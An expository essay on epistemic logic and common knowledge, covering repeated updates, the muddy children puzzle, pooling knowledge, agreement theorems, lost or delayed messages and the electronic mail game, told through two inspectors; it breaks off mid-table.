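Sadzik's counterexample uses a board on which Ada may send Ben a message and Ben acknowledges any message he receives. Either may be lost.

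```
   no message ---Ben--- message lost ---Ada--- reply lost ---Ben--- reply arrives
```

Spoiler puts all the blue stones on "no message", so Constructor has to put all the red ones there too. Spoiler then moves one blue stone to "message lost", and Constructor has to send a red stone after it. Otherwise Spoiler switches to red and picks Ada, and the lone blue stone can only stay put or move to "reply lost", where there is no red stone either. Spoiler keeps moving the blue stone until it reaches the far end, and the red stone has to follow at each step. Every blue stone that crosses therefore requires at least one red stone to cross. There is one fewer red stone than blue, so eventually a blue stone remains on "no message" without a red one, and Spoiler wins. This strategy works for every t.

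Sadzik turns the game into a sequence of updates by giving each event its own independent fact as a precondition. The starting model has 16 worlds, one for each combination of the four facts, and neither agent can tell any of them apart. Repeating the update produces infinitely many models, no two of them bisimilar. The relations on the board are the ordinary ones for knowledge, so the failure does not depend on false beliefs. It also does not depend on messages that are sent only if earlier ones arrived, as in the coordinated attack problem.

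The refutation does not weaken the result about common knowledge. The models keep changing, but only in the truth of ever more deeply nested sentences, and the order of mutual knowledge of a plain fact stays fixed. *Convergence, Continuity and Recurrence in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2017) treats the process as a dynamical system and presents a proposition as a partial vindication of the conjecture. With factual preconditions, the sequence of models converges to a single limit, even if it never reaches that limit and even if the starting model is infinite. Sadzik's result is used to show that there is only one limit.

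### Events that depend on what people know

Without the restriction to factual events, a sentence can switch between true and false forever. Sadzik's example of this, which has two worlds and two events, can be retold with the inspectors. Ada knows whether there is a violation and Ben does not. Every evening Ben truthfully tells Ada that he does not know of a violation. At the same moment, an informant may tip him off without Ada noticing. A tip comes only if there is a violation and Ada knew, before Ben spoke, that he did not know of it. Suppose there is a violation but no tip ever comes.

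```
At the start and after every even round

   no v   ---Ben---   v

After every odd round

   no v   ---Ben---   v, no tip   ---Ada---   v, tip
```

Before the first evening, Ada knows that Ben does not know of the violation, so a tip is possible that evening. Afterwards she can no longer be sure that he does not know. On the second evening Ben says that he still does not know, so Ada learns that no tip came on the first. She also knows that no tip came on the second, because she was unsure about Ben's knowledge before he spoke. The inspectors now know what they knew at the start, and the cycle repeats from the third evening. "Ada knows that Ben does not know of the violation" is therefore false after every odd-numbered evening and true after every even-numbered one.

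*Convergence, Continuity and Recurrence in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* shows that when events have preconditions about knowledge, the models can keep returning arbitrarily close to earlier ones without ever settling into a cycle. The same can happen with purely factual preconditions if the events change the facts.

There is also no general method for predicting the outcome. Sadzik proves that, once events may depend on knowledge, no algorithm can decide which sentences about the long run can be true. Van Ditmarsch suggests that such results may explain why few logicians have added repeated updates to their formal languages. Logicians have mostly studied repetition from outside these languages, one kind of update at a time.

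Repetition can also achieve more here than with factual events. In the muddy children puzzle, the children's answers reveal new information each time the father repeats his question, because what they can truthfully say depends on what they know by then.

### Observers who can be ranked

Sadzik proves that repeating an event from a finite starting model produces only finitely many different models if the agents' relations are those of knowledge and all the agents can be ranked by how much they observe. Ada ranks above Ben if she can tell apart any two events that he can. This result holds even when preconditions refer to knowledge. The models may still cycle, as in the example with the informant, where the agents are ranked because Ben can tell the two events apart and Ada cannot.

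The proof attaches a label with several parts to each event. The first part lists the starting worlds at which the event is possible. The second lists the first parts of all events that the best-informed observer cannot distinguish from it. The third lists the second parts of all events that the next observer cannot distinguish from it, and so on down the ranking. With two starting worlds and two observers, there are 4 possible first parts, 2⁴ = 16 possible second parts and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible third parts. A history of any length counts as one large event in which the observers have the same ranking, so it gets a label too. Histories with the same label have the same effect on the starting model. Since there are finitely many labels, the models must eventually repeat.

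The labels can stop at the last observer because the observers are ranked. The events that Ben cannot tell apart form groups. If Ada ranks above Ben, each of her groups lies inside one of his, so after a Ben step, an Ada step stays within the same Ben group. On the board with the messages, an Ada step leads from one of Ben's groups into another, so each further step may reach something new.

Of the four kinds of look described earlier, the public one, the semi-private one and the private one that Ben suspects are ranked. Sadzik notes that the result also extends to the fully private look. Therefore, when Ada repeats a private look that Ben suspects, the models keep growing but are all bisimilar to the four-world model after her first look. All that matters about her is whether there is a violation and whether she has looked at least once.

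A model can stop growing without anyone gaining common knowledge. If Ada repeats her semi-private look every day, the two-world model from the first day never changes. Ben always knows that she knows whether there is a violation, but he never finds out whether there is one.

A model can also stay finite without ranking. At the river, Ada can tell apart some events that Ben cannot, and Ben can tell apart some that Ada cannot, yet the model never has more than five distinct worlds. Sadzik states without proof that a certain formula picks out exactly the two-agent event models that fail to stay finite. The river board satisfies this formula even though Constructor wins the pebble game on it, so the formula wrongly includes a model that stays finite.

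### An alarm clock that an AI can read

A repeated event that changes the facts can raise the order of mutual knowledge each round. *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) studies a game in which this happens, yet the players never attain common knowledge.

A person has an alarm clock with two buttons. "Reset" turns the alarm off, and "toggle" switches it between on and off. The clock does not display whether the alarm is on. The person may have pressed a button in her sleep, so in the morning she does not know whether it is on. An AI assistant can read the clock's memory, so it always knows whether the alarm is on, but it cannot detect which button she presses. She and the assistant cannot communicate. She now presses reset, and the alarm is off.

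```
   began off,  ---human---  began on,  ---AI---  began on,  ---human---  began off,
   reset                    reset                toggle                  toggle
   (now off)                (now off)            (now off)               (now on)
```

The person knows which button she pressed but not how the alarm began. The AI knows how it began, but if it went from on to off, the AI can't tell which button she pressed, because either could have turned it off. If the alarm began off, the shortest chain to a world where it is on has three steps, so "the alarm is off" is second-order but not third-order mutual knowledge. If she presses reset again, the shortest chain has five steps. Farestam and Gurov prove by induction that each further reset adds two steps, so n resets give mutual knowledge of order 2n but not of order 2n + 1, and no number of resets produces common knowledge.

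Their theorem gives this count whether the alarm was initially on or off, but the count is exact only if the alarm was initially off. If it was initially on, the actual world is the second in the diagram, one step closer to the end, so the order is 2n − 1. The conclusion about common knowledge is the same in both cases.

In the river example, the order of knowledge stayed at one, but in the clock example it rises without limit. The argument about repeating the events in a chain does not apply to the clock, because pressing a button can change whether the alarm is on, and the button's effect depends on the current state. For example, pressing toggle once may turn the alarm on, but pressing it twice returns the alarm to its original state.

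The result depends on the AI being unable to detect the presses. If it could, and both knew this as part of the rules, one reset would make it common knowledge that the alarm is off, because the AI could tell a reset from a toggle. A light on the clock that the person could see would have the same effect, provided it was common knowledge that she could see it. So would removing the toggle button. Even with both buttons, one reset would be enough if it were common knowledge that she never uses toggle. Without such changes, each side lacks exactly the information the other observes, and they have no way to make up for it.

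Farestam and Gurov also conclude that the AI cannot always know the person's state of knowledge. That is true, but it differs from the claim about common knowledge, and the AI's ignorance is quite limited. If the alarm began off and the person presses only reset, the AI can identify every press, since toggle would have turned the alarm on. If it began on, the AI is unsure only about the first press. After the second reset, the AI knows that she knows the alarm is off, because it was off before that press and only reset could have left it off. After many presses, the two lack only mutual knowledge of a very high order.

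Whether that matters depends on the task. The paper suggests that if an AI can follow only ten levels of "everyone knows that", five resets are enough to trick it into an incorrect state of knowledge. After five resets from off, the tenth level holds and the eleventh fails, so the AI would be wrong only if it assumed from the first ten levels that all the higher ones hold too. That mistake would do harm in a task where, as with the generals, nobody may ever risk acting alone. In the sailboat game with its original stakes, one level was enough.

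## What turns scattered observations into common knowledge?

In the river example, neither inspector could tell whether the other had seen a slick, however long they watched. If each inspector can see the other look, the slick becomes common knowledge after each has looked once.

### Looking in full view

Suppose Ada goes to a clear window while Ben watches her, and then Ben goes to the window while Ada watches him. They say nothing, and neither can see what the other sees. It is common knowledge that whoever looks sees a violation exactly when there is one. The site is in fact breaking the rule.

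Ada's look is the semi-private observation worked through earlier. It leaves two worlds.

```
   (1, s)  v   ---Ben---   (2, t)  no v
```

Ben's look has the same event model with the roles swapped. Let *s′* be the event that Ben sees a violation and *t′* the event that he sees there is none. Only *s′* can happen at the first world and only *t′* at the second, so two of the four world-event pairs remain. Ada could already tell the two worlds apart, and Ben can tell *s′* from *t′*, so neither has a line between the new worlds.

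```
   (1, s, s′)  v               (2, t, t′)  no v
```

No chain leads from the actual world to a world without *v*, so the violation is common knowledge. Ada didn't see what Ben saw, but she knows *v*, and she knows that Ben, looking accurately at a site with a violation, must have seen it.

Ada looked first, but she does not acquire the common knowledge before Ben does. Ben learns *v* only when he looks, and at that moment Ada learns that he knows it. Their information therefore changes simultaneously, as Halpern and Moses require.

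Everyone has to see the act of looking, but nobody has to see what it showed. The accuracy of the looks matters just as much. Suppose Ben sometimes overlooks a violation. His look then has two possible events, "Ben spots it", which requires *v*, and "Ben spots nothing", which requires nothing. If he does spot it, the update gives:

```
   v, Ben spots it   ---Ada---   v, Ben misses it   ---Ben---   no v
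```

This is the same chain as in the example of the blind, so doubt about whether Ben noticed limits it just as doubt about whether he looked does. By the argument about repeated factual events, further looks of the same kind do not extend the chain beyond two steps.

Watching each other look also fails to produce common knowledge when neither person can see the whole fact. If Ada can see only the valve through her window and Ben can see only the pump through his, the violation remains distributed knowledge however long they watch. They have to communicate, although they may not have to mention the pump or the valve.

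### What public silence reveals

In a three-child version of the muddy children puzzle, the first two children have dirty foreheads and the third is clean. Their father says that at least one of them is dirty, then starts asking who knows her own state. If D stands for dirty and C for clean, the actual world is DDC. Eight worlds are possible before he speaks, and no child can tell apart two worlds that differ only in whether her own forehead is dirty. Van Benthem treats every public event as an announcement, which removes the worlds where it would be false.

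| What happens in public | Worlds removed | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| The father says that at least one child is dirty | CCC | The other seven |
| First question: no child knows | DCC, CDC, CCD | DDC, DCD, CDD, DDD |
| Second question: the first two know, the third does not | DCD, CDD, DDD | DDC |

At DCC, the first child would see two clean faces and, with CCC ruled out, know at once that she was dirty. The children's silence after the first question therefore rules out every world with exactly one dirty child. The first child, who could not tell DDC from CDC before, now knows that the world is DDC, and the second child reaches the same conclusion by the same reasoning. The third sees two dirty faces and still cannot tell DDC from DDD. But at DDD nobody would have known the answer to the second question, so when the other two answer it, she learns that she is clean.

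The father's remark told none of the children anything new about the mud, because each could already see at least one dirty face. But before he spoke, the first child could not rule out CDC, and in CDC the second child would see only clean faces and could not rule out CCC. His remark publicly ruled out CCC, so the first child now knew that in CDC the second would know she was dirty. Had he only asked his question, the children's silence would have ruled out none of the eight worlds, however often he asked, because no child knows her own state in any of them when all eight are included.

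In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson (2015) describes a hundred muddy children who are repeatedly asked to stand if they know they are muddy. Without further information, they stay seated no matter how many times they are asked. But if the teacher first announces that at least one of them is muddy, they all stand at the hundredth request. When nobody stands at the first request, it becomes common knowledge that at least two are muddy, after the second that at least three are, and so on. Every child has to see that nobody stood up, and to see that the others saw it too.

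Ada and Ben can use silence in the same way. Suppose the valve is open and the pump is running, but Ada sees only the valve and Ben sees only the pump. Somebody asks them both, in each other's hearing, whether they know if the site is breaking the rule, and they answer at the same time. If the valve were shut, Ada would know that there was no violation, and if the pump were off, Ben would. Both say that they don't know, which can happen in only one of the four possible worlds, the one where the valve is open and the pump is running, so their answers make the violation common knowledge.

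They have also made themselves false, since Ada and Ben now know. The muddy children's first silence has the same effect. Van Benthem uses it to show that what people hear in public doesn't always become common knowledge. Plain facts do, but when people hear a statement about what they know, only the fact that it was true when they heard it is sure to become common knowledge. He cites a theorem from modal logic that identifies some statements that do become common knowledge themselves. Leaving aside statements about common knowledge, the ones that never turn false when worlds disappear are those that can be expressed with plain facts, their negations, "and", "or" and "knows".

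### Pooling everything

Observers on good terms can show each other their notes. *Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2021) models this as one agent reading another's database rather than as a series of announcements, because a sentence stating everything an agent knows may be enormous, and some formal languages have no such sentence.

In a "semi-public" reading event, it is common knowledge who reads whose information, but only the readers learn what it contains. This works like a semi-private observation, except that an agent reads another agent's notes instead of observing the site. The update keeps every world but removes lines between worlds that an agent could not previously tell apart. After reading, she can tell two worlds apart if she or anyone whose notes she has read could do so before.

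If Ada reads Ben's notes on the pump while he watches, all her lines disappear, because Ben could tell apart the worlds that she could not. She then knows there is a violation. Ben's lines stay, so he still doesn't know this, though he knows that she knows whether there is one. If each reads the other's notes, no lines remain and *v* is common knowledge.

Baltag and Smets give the general law. Write [share_G] for "after the members of G openly share all they know with one another". For any plain fact *p*,

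```
   D_G p   ↔   [share_G] C_G p
```

After the exchange, each member keeps only the lines that all of them had before. Any world that a chain of these lines reaches can also be reached by a single line, so the difference between distributed and common knowledge disappears. The law also implies that a group that only shares information among its own members cannot make a plain fact common knowledge unless it was already distributed knowledge among them. Van Benthem proves that two agents can complete the exchange with one statement each, provided that each says the most informative thing she can.

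The exchange has to be open. Baltag and Smets also describe a case where two agents secretly read each other's databases, and each considers it possible that the other is doing the same. If Ada and Ben do this, both learn of the violation. But Ada cannot tell whether Ben has read her notes, and if he has not, he cannot rule out that the valve is shut. This chain of two steps means they have only first-order mutual knowledge, even though they exchanged exactly the same information as in the open exchange. An open exchange also requires that messages arrive and that nobody tells different people different things.

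Larger groups can sometimes reach common knowledge without bringing everyone together. Suppose a second pair of inspectors watches the same site, one seeing only the valve and the other only the pump. Each pair compares notes, and it is common knowledge among all four that both pairs do. The violation then becomes common knowledge among all four, even though the two pairs never communicate with each other.

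The condition for this is what Baltag and Smets call common distributed knowledge. Each pair has distributed knowledge of *v*, each has distributed knowledge that the other pair has it, and so on without end. The condition fails if the second pair's view of the pump may be blocked and the first pair cannot see whether it is. Each pair may then learn of the violation when its members share what they know, while the first pair remains unsure whether the second has learned of it.

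Shi (2025), in *Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge*, extends the language so that common and distributed knowledge can combine in any order and to any depth. The order matters. Suppose a third inspector, Cleo, sees neither the pump nor the valve, only a warning light. It comes on if the pump is running with the valve open, or if the pump is off with the valve shut. There are two ways to pool information with her:

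- Ada and Ben write Cleo a joint report containing only what is already common knowledge between them. About the positions of the pump and the valve they have nothing of that kind, so Cleo learns nothing.
- Ada and Ben each read Cleo's notes, in full view of each other. Ada sees the open valve, reads that the light is on and works out that the pump is running. Ben works out that the valve is open. Everything about the site is now common knowledge between them.

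Shi proves the general relation, using a card game as the example. Anything Cleo would know after reading the joint report would be common knowledge between Ada and Ben after they read her notes. The warning light case shows that they may have much more common knowledge than that. A joint report restricted to common ground can therefore leave out most of what its writers have seen.

Shi's language can also describe mixtures of common and distributed knowledge that Baltag and Smets's language cannot. These mixtures are needed to state a general law for computing what will be common knowledge after a secret reading from what is true before it. Baltag and Smets found no such law, but Shi's language has laws of this kind for both open and secret readings.

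### Knowledge that sharing destroys

The law about sharing covers only plain facts. When Ada sees only the open valve and Ben only the running pump, the sentence "the site is breaking the rule and neither inspector knows it" is distributed knowledge, because it is true in the actual world, the only one that neither of them can rule out. Once they compare notes, both know of the violation, so the sentence becomes false and nobody can know it.

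In van Benthem's example, a group has distributed knowledge that none of its members knows where a treasure is. When the members pool what they know, the treasure's location may become common knowledge. Whether a sentence such as "Ada doesn't know" is true at one world also depends on other worlds, including some that the group as a whole can rule out. Sharing removes exactly the worlds the group can rule out.

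Ada and Ben can still have common knowledge of the past-tense sentence "there was a violation and neither of them knew." This doesn't affect the stop order, which depends only on the violation.

### Exchanging opinions

Inspectors who can't share their notes, perhaps because the notes would expose an informant, can still tell each other how likely they think a violation is. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) study two agents who start from the same prior probabilities and whose information partitions each have finitely many cells. The agents take turns announcing their current probability for an event, and each revises it after hearing the other's. The paper proves that the two probabilities become equal after finitely many steps.

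The four-world counterexample from the discussion of Aumann's theorem shows how this works. The violation occurs at worlds 1 and 4, and the actual world is 1. Ada's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Ben's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. This time, Ada and Ben say their probabilities aloud.

| Statement | Worlds at which the speaker would have said this | World newly ruled out in public |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
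| Ben: 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| Ada: 1/2 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Ben: 1/2 | 1, 2 | None |

Ada's second statement repeats her first, but Ben learns something new from it. If the actual world were 3, Ada would have ruled out world 4 after hearing Ben's statement and answered 0. Because she repeats 1/2, Ben can rule out world 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well. The children's silence works the same way. A later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), suggests reading the silence of someone whose turn it is to speak as a repetition of her last opinion.

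The exchange must end because, as Aaronson explains, any statement that can teach the listener something splits one of the listener's cells. If people forget nothing, their cells never merge again, and finitely many worlds allow only finitely many splits. Liang (2022) writes in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* that the number of steps is smaller than the number of Ada's cells plus the number of Ben's.

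When no further statement would split a cell, Ada would announce the same number at every world in the merged block that contains the actual world, so her number is common knowledge. The same is true of Ben's. The argument Liang gives for Aumann's theorem then shows that the two numbers are equal. The block consists of whole cells of Ada's, and in each of these cells the violation has the probability she announces, so it has that probability in the block as a whole. The block also consists of whole cells of Ben's, so the violation's probability in the block equals his number too.

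Someone listening to the exchange could easily misjudge its progress. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show in their 1982 paper that for any number n, two agents can repeat the same conflicting opinions for n − 1 steps and then suddenly agree. Matching opinions can also mislead. The table below rescales a construction from *Rational Dialogues* to 80 equally likely cases. Ada knows which row contains the actual case, and Ben knows which column.

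| | Ben sees column 1 | Ben sees column 2 | Ben sees column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada sees row 1** | 9 with *v*, 3 without | No cases | 24 without |
| **Ada sees row 2** | No cases | 3 with *v* | 9 without |
| **Ada sees row 3** | 24 without | 8 with *v* | No cases |

Suppose the actual case is in the top left cell. Ada says 1/4, but Ben learns nothing from this because a quarter of the cases in every row have a violation. Ben also says 1/4, since 9 of the 36 cases in his column have one. In either of the other columns, he would have been certain whether there was a violation, so Ada can infer that he sees the first column. In her row and his column, 9 of the 12 cases have a violation, so she now says 3/4, and then Ben does too.

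Longer versions of the construction can produce almost any conversation. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite sequence of opinions can begin an exchange between two perfectly rational people, provided that whenever one claims complete certainty, by saying 0 or 1, the other immediately agrees. A supervisor who has only the transcript therefore cannot conclude from two equal numbers that the inspectors have finished, or from large swings that they are reasoning badly.

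The theorem needs the shared prior. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) describes two agents with different priors who announce the expected value of a security. One says 1/3 and the other says −1/3. Neither learns anything from the other's number, so they disagree forever, and their disagreement is common knowledge. The theorem also needs the opinions to become common knowledge, because no finite order of mutual knowledge guarantees agreement. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) credits this point to the 1982 paper.

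Aaronson points out that real arguments are not much like these exchanges. Suppose Ada says 30 percent, and Ben takes this into account and says 60 percent. If they are rational and share a prior, Ben should expect Ada's next figure to average 60 percent, so it should be about as likely to land above 60 as below it. Most people would expect her to stay below 60. Aaronson considers two explanations. People may not be rational and honest enough (or may not trust one another to be), or they may have different priors. Either would be enough to stop Ada and Ben from converging in the way the theorem describes.

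### Agreement that leaves information unused

Even when the theorem applies, two people may agree on a different opinion from the one they would have reached by showing each other their notes. Suppose the permit also requires the pump to run whenever the valve is shut. The site now breaks the rule if the pump runs with the valve open or is off with the valve shut. The four worlds are equally likely.

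```
   1: pump on,  valve open (v)   ---Ada---   2: pump off, valve open
           |                                         |
          Ben                                       Ben
           |                                         |
   3: pump on,  valve shut       ---Ada---   4: pump off, valve shut (v)
```

Ada's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Ben's are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Every cell contains one world with a violation and one without, so whatever Ada and Ben see, each gives a violation probability 1/2. Their opinions are equal and common knowledge from the start, and repeating them doesn't rule out any worlds. Yet at world 1, Ada knows that the valve is open and Ben knows that the pump is running, so together they could be certain of the violation. Liang uses the same four states to show that opinions can converge without people pooling their information.

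The exchange would have worked under the original permit. Ada would see the open valve and say 1/2. She would say 0 if it were shut, so Ben would learn that the valve was open and answer 1.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe failures like the one under the new permit as rare, and prove that with probability 1 the exchange leads in one step to the opinion that direct sharing would have produced. The four worlds suggest why, since the failure there depends on an exact tie between Ada's two cells. If the worlds instead have probabilities 0.251, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.249, Ada gives the violation a probability of about 50.1 percent when the valve is open and 49.9 percent when it is shut. Ben can then infer the valve's position from her number and work out the rest, but only if she reports tenths of a percent and he knows exactly how she arrived at them. If she rounds to the nearest percent, or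 just says "about even", her report is the same either way and Ben can't tell whether the valve is open.

Adding more observers is not enough to solve the problem. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2013) discusses a group whose members each privately see a random 0 or 1 and try to judge whether the sum is odd. Everyone gives this probability 1/2, and everyone knows that everyone does. The group's best guess is right half the time, however large the group is.

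They also show that such cases cannot arise if the fact is as likely to be true as false and the members' private signals are independent of one another once one knows whether it is true. If the members' opinions then become common knowledge, by any process, the opinion they share is the one they would hold if each had seen every signal. With independent signals, each piece of evidence counts for or against a violation by an amount that does not depend on the others. Under the new permit, by contrast, an open valve counts in favor of a violation if the pump is running and against it if the pump is off, so Ben cannot use Ada's evidence unless he knows what it is.

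The theorem is about probabilities, and announcing only a decision can lose information even when the signals are independent. In another example from Mossel and colleagues, each person in a large population has a private signal that is right with probability 2/3. A hundred of them, called the Senate, share their signals and announce which of two actions looks better. Everyone else reasonably follows the Senate, because one such signal cannot outweigh its decision. The preferred action is then common knowledge, but adding people to the population does not change the chance that it is wrong, because their signals don't affect the decision. Common knowledge of the decision does become reliable in large groups if private signals can be arbitrarily convincing in either direction, because a few people will then have evidence strong enough to overrule the rest.

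It is safer for Ada and Ben to tell each other what they saw, because "the valve is open" and "the pump is running" together settle the question under either permit. Saying "one half" settles it only under the original permit.

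## Why can messages between observers fall short?

When Ada and Ben compared notes face to face, each could see the other receive the information. Suppose instead that Ben works in an office across town and only Ada has a window. She sees a violation and sends Ben a message, which he acknowledges. As before, the stop order needs both inspectors. Neither will issue it unless there is a violation, and neither will risk issuing it alone.

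### Messages that may get lost

If Ada's message arrives, Ben knows *v*. But Ada does not know that he knows, because the message may have been lost. If Ben's acknowledgement arrives, Ada knows that he knows, but Ben cannot tell whether it arrived. Each message that arrives adds one order of mutual knowledge, but the next order is still missing because the sender does not know whether the message arrived.

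Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after a story about two generals on separate hilltops whose messenger has to cross enemy territory. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) traces the name to a 1978 text by Jim Gray and cites a similar argument from 1975.

No number of acknowledgements is enough for Ada and Ben to act. Suppose some procedure did let them issue the order, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which they would. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so she issues the order either way. Her partner must then do the same, or she might issue it alone. They would therefore issue the order even without the last message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. The number cannot be zero either, because Ben would then have heard nothing about a violation.

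Halpern and Moses prove a more general theorem. They define communication as not guaranteed when it is always possible that no further messages will arrive, and someone who has received nothing for a while cannot rule out that nobody else has received anything in that time either. Under these conditions, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge at that time even if no messages had arrived.

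The proof removes the messages one at a time, starting with the last. Suppose Ben received it. Ada has received nothing since, so she cannot tell the actual course of events from one in which this message got lost. A line of hers therefore joins the two, and the same things are always common knowledge at both ends of a line. The second course of events has at least one fewer delivered message, and the same argument applies to it. Repeating the argument gives a chain from the actual world to one in which no message arrived, where Ben has no reason to believe there was a violation.

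Some facts can become common knowledge without messages. If both inspectors can see the same accurate clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five. The proof uses only the second condition, so the theorem also applies to messages that are certain to arrive but may take any length of time.

Ada and Ben can do much better if they accept a small risk. If each message has an independent 1 in 10 chance of getting lost, Ada can send ten copies and issue the order, and Ben can issue it when he receives any of them. The chance that she acts alone is then one in ten billion.

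### Messages that arrive at an uncertain moment

Halpern and Moses then consider a link that never loses a message. It is common knowledge that a message arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. Ada sends Ben a message at time t. The message does not state the time, and Ben does not know in advance when she will send it. Let *m* be the fact that she has sent it.

Ben knows *m* when Ada's message arrives. The message, sent at t, may take up to ε, so Ada cannot be sure that he knows *m* until t + ε. Ben cannot tell whether the message was delayed, and for all he knows Ada sent it at the moment he received it, so he has to wait another ε before he can be sure that she knows he knows. He may have received it as late as t + ε, so Ada must wait until t + 2ε to be sure that his wait is over. Each further round of "Ada knows that Ben knows" adds another ε, so k rounds take until t +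 kε. Common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so Ada and Ben never reach it.

The chain of possible courses of events shows what goes wrong.

```
   sent at t,     ---Ada---  sent at t,       ---Ben---  sent at t + ε,   ---Ada---  sent at t + ε,    ---Ben--- ...
   arrives at t              arrives at t + ε            arrives at t + ε            arrives at t + 2ε
```

Each Ben line leads to a later sending time, so whatever the time is now, the chain eventually reaches a course of events in which Ada has not yet sent anything.

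Messages can fail to create common knowledge even when people acknowledge them. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Yannai Gonczarowski and Yoram Moses consider two people who exchange messages for as long as they like, without synchronized watches. In one history, Ada's messages take one second and Ben's take two, and in another the times are reversed. Ada's experience is the same in both histories, and so is Ben's, except that his is shifted by a second. They may learn that a round trip takes three seconds, but not how long each direction takes, and no new fact becomes common knowledge.

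Halpern and Moses describe two ways to remove the obstacle. If every message took exactly ε seconds, *m* would become common knowledge at t + ε. Common knowledge is also possible with an uncertain delay if Ada and Ben share an exact clock and Ada writes the sending time in her message. If she writes "sent at noon", both know that the message will have arrived by noon plus ε. At that time it becomes common knowledge that she sent it, even though Ada still does not know whether it arrived immediately or after the delay. The clock alone would not be enough, because Ben would know when he received the message but not when Ada sent it.

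Real clocks and delays are never this exact. Halpern and Moses prove that if there is any uncertainty about when each participant starts and how long each message takes, nothing becomes common knowledge that was not already so at the start. Strictly speaking, this applies to people too, since the muddy children do not all take in their father's words at exactly the same moment. This problem did not arise in the earlier examples where Ada and Ben looked or spoke in full view of each other, because product update treats such an event as a single step for everyone.

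### Common knowledge spread over time

Many joint tasks do not require perfect simultaneity, so Halpern and Moses define weaker notions of common knowledge. Ordinary common knowledge of *v* is the weakest condition X that holds exactly when everyone knows both *v* and X. The weaker notions keep the form of this definition but change what "everyone knows" means.

```
   common knowledge                 X  ↔  E (v ∧ X)      everyone knows now
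   ε-common knowledge               X  ↔  E^ε (v ∧ X)    everyone knows at some point within an interval

of length ε that includes now
   time-stamped common knowledge    X  ↔  E^T (v ∧ X)    everyone knows when their own clock reads T
   eventual common knowledge        X  ↔  E^◇ (v ∧ X)    everyone knows at some time or other
```

Each notion supports a different kind of joint action.

| Notion | Joint action it supports | Communication that can produce it |
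|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Both act at the same instant | A known limit on delivery time, an exact shared clock and a time-stamped message |
| ε-common knowledge | Both act within ε of each other | A broadcast that reaches everyone within ε of one another |
| Time-stamped common knowledge | Each acts when their own clock reads T | Known limits on delivery time and on the difference between clocks, and a message that names T |
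| Eventual common knowledge | If one acts, the other does so sooner or later | Certain delivery, with no limit on how long it takes |

Halpern and Moses call a broadcast channel synchronous if every message reaches everyone between L and L + ε after it is sent, for some known L and ε. Someone who receives a message on such a channel knows that everyone else receives it within ε of when she does, and that they will know the same about her. So the fact that it was sent is ε-common knowledge as soon as the first person receives it. In the example with the uncertain delay, Ada and Ben have ε-common knowledge of *m* from the moment she sends the message. If any two stop orders filed within ε of each other take effect, Ada can file hers when she sends the message and Ben can file his when he receives it.

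Suppose a message takes at most ten minutes to arrive and the inspectors' clocks differ by at most five. At noon on her clock, Ada sends a message saying that there is a violation and that the message will arrive by 12:15 on both clocks. The two inspectors then have time-stamped common knowledge of the message at 12:15, and each can issue the order when their own clock reads 12:15. If the clocks agreed exactly, this would be ordinary common knowledge. Because they may differ by up to five minutes, it is ε-common knowledge with ε equal to five minutes.

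A known schedule can also make silence informative. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, two machines with synchronized clocks send each other "OK" at every tick, but only if all earlier messages have arrived on time. If Ada and Ben do this every hour and one of Ada's messages gets lost, Ben notices and stays silent, so Ada learns of the failure within an hour. The failure is then ε-common knowledge, with ε equal to one hour. Successful delivery of a message never becomes ε-common knowledge, because a fact can become ε-common knowledge over a link that may lose messages only if it could do so with no messages arriving.

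The same restriction applies to eventual common knowledge. So if messages may get lost, the generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will too. They can guarantee this if every message is sure to arrive, even with no limit on how long it takes, but they cannot set a deadline for the second attack.

The definitions use equations instead of endless lists of "everyone will eventually know that" because every statement in such a list can be true even when the joint action is impossible. Suppose the generals' messenger happens to get through every time, forever. Then every statement of the form "everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know that ... the first general favors attacking" is true, however long it is. But the generals never have eventual common knowledge that the first general favors attacking, and neither can safely attack. The looser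 timing also causes a problem when facts change. If a valve opens and shuts within the same interval, everyone may count as knowing within ε both that the valve is open and that it is shut. Past violations don't cause this problem, because it stays true that they happened.

People can sometimes safely treat a fact as common knowledge when it is not quite common knowledge. Halpern and Moses compare this to sites in a distributed database that record the same transaction at slightly different times, so their records briefly disagree and then match. Acting as if the records already matched does harm only if something important depends on them while they still disagree.

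### The electronic mail game

The generals refuse to take any risk, and this may seem to be the only reason they can't act. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) replaces their strict rule with probabilities and payoffs. Lederman uses a version with simple numbers, which can be retold with the inspectors.

There is a violation with probability 1/2, and only Ada can see whether there is one. Each inspector then decides whether to issue the stop order.

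| | Ben issues | Ben holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada issues** | 1 each if there is a violation, −2 each if not | −2 for Ada, 0 for Ben |
| **Ada holds back** | 0 for Ada, −2 for Ben | 0 each |

If there is a violation, Ada's computer automatically sends a message to Ben's. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has an independent 1 in 10 chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each inspector then sees how many messages their own computer sent. If n messages arrived, the violation is mutual knowledge of order n.

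Suppose it is common knowledge that both inspectors are rational, meaning each chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs. Ada certainly holds back if there is no violation. The other cases follow one at a time. In the last column of the table, we make the most favorable assumption about anything not yet settled.

| Who is deciding | What they think happened | Best possible average from issuing |
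|---|---|---|
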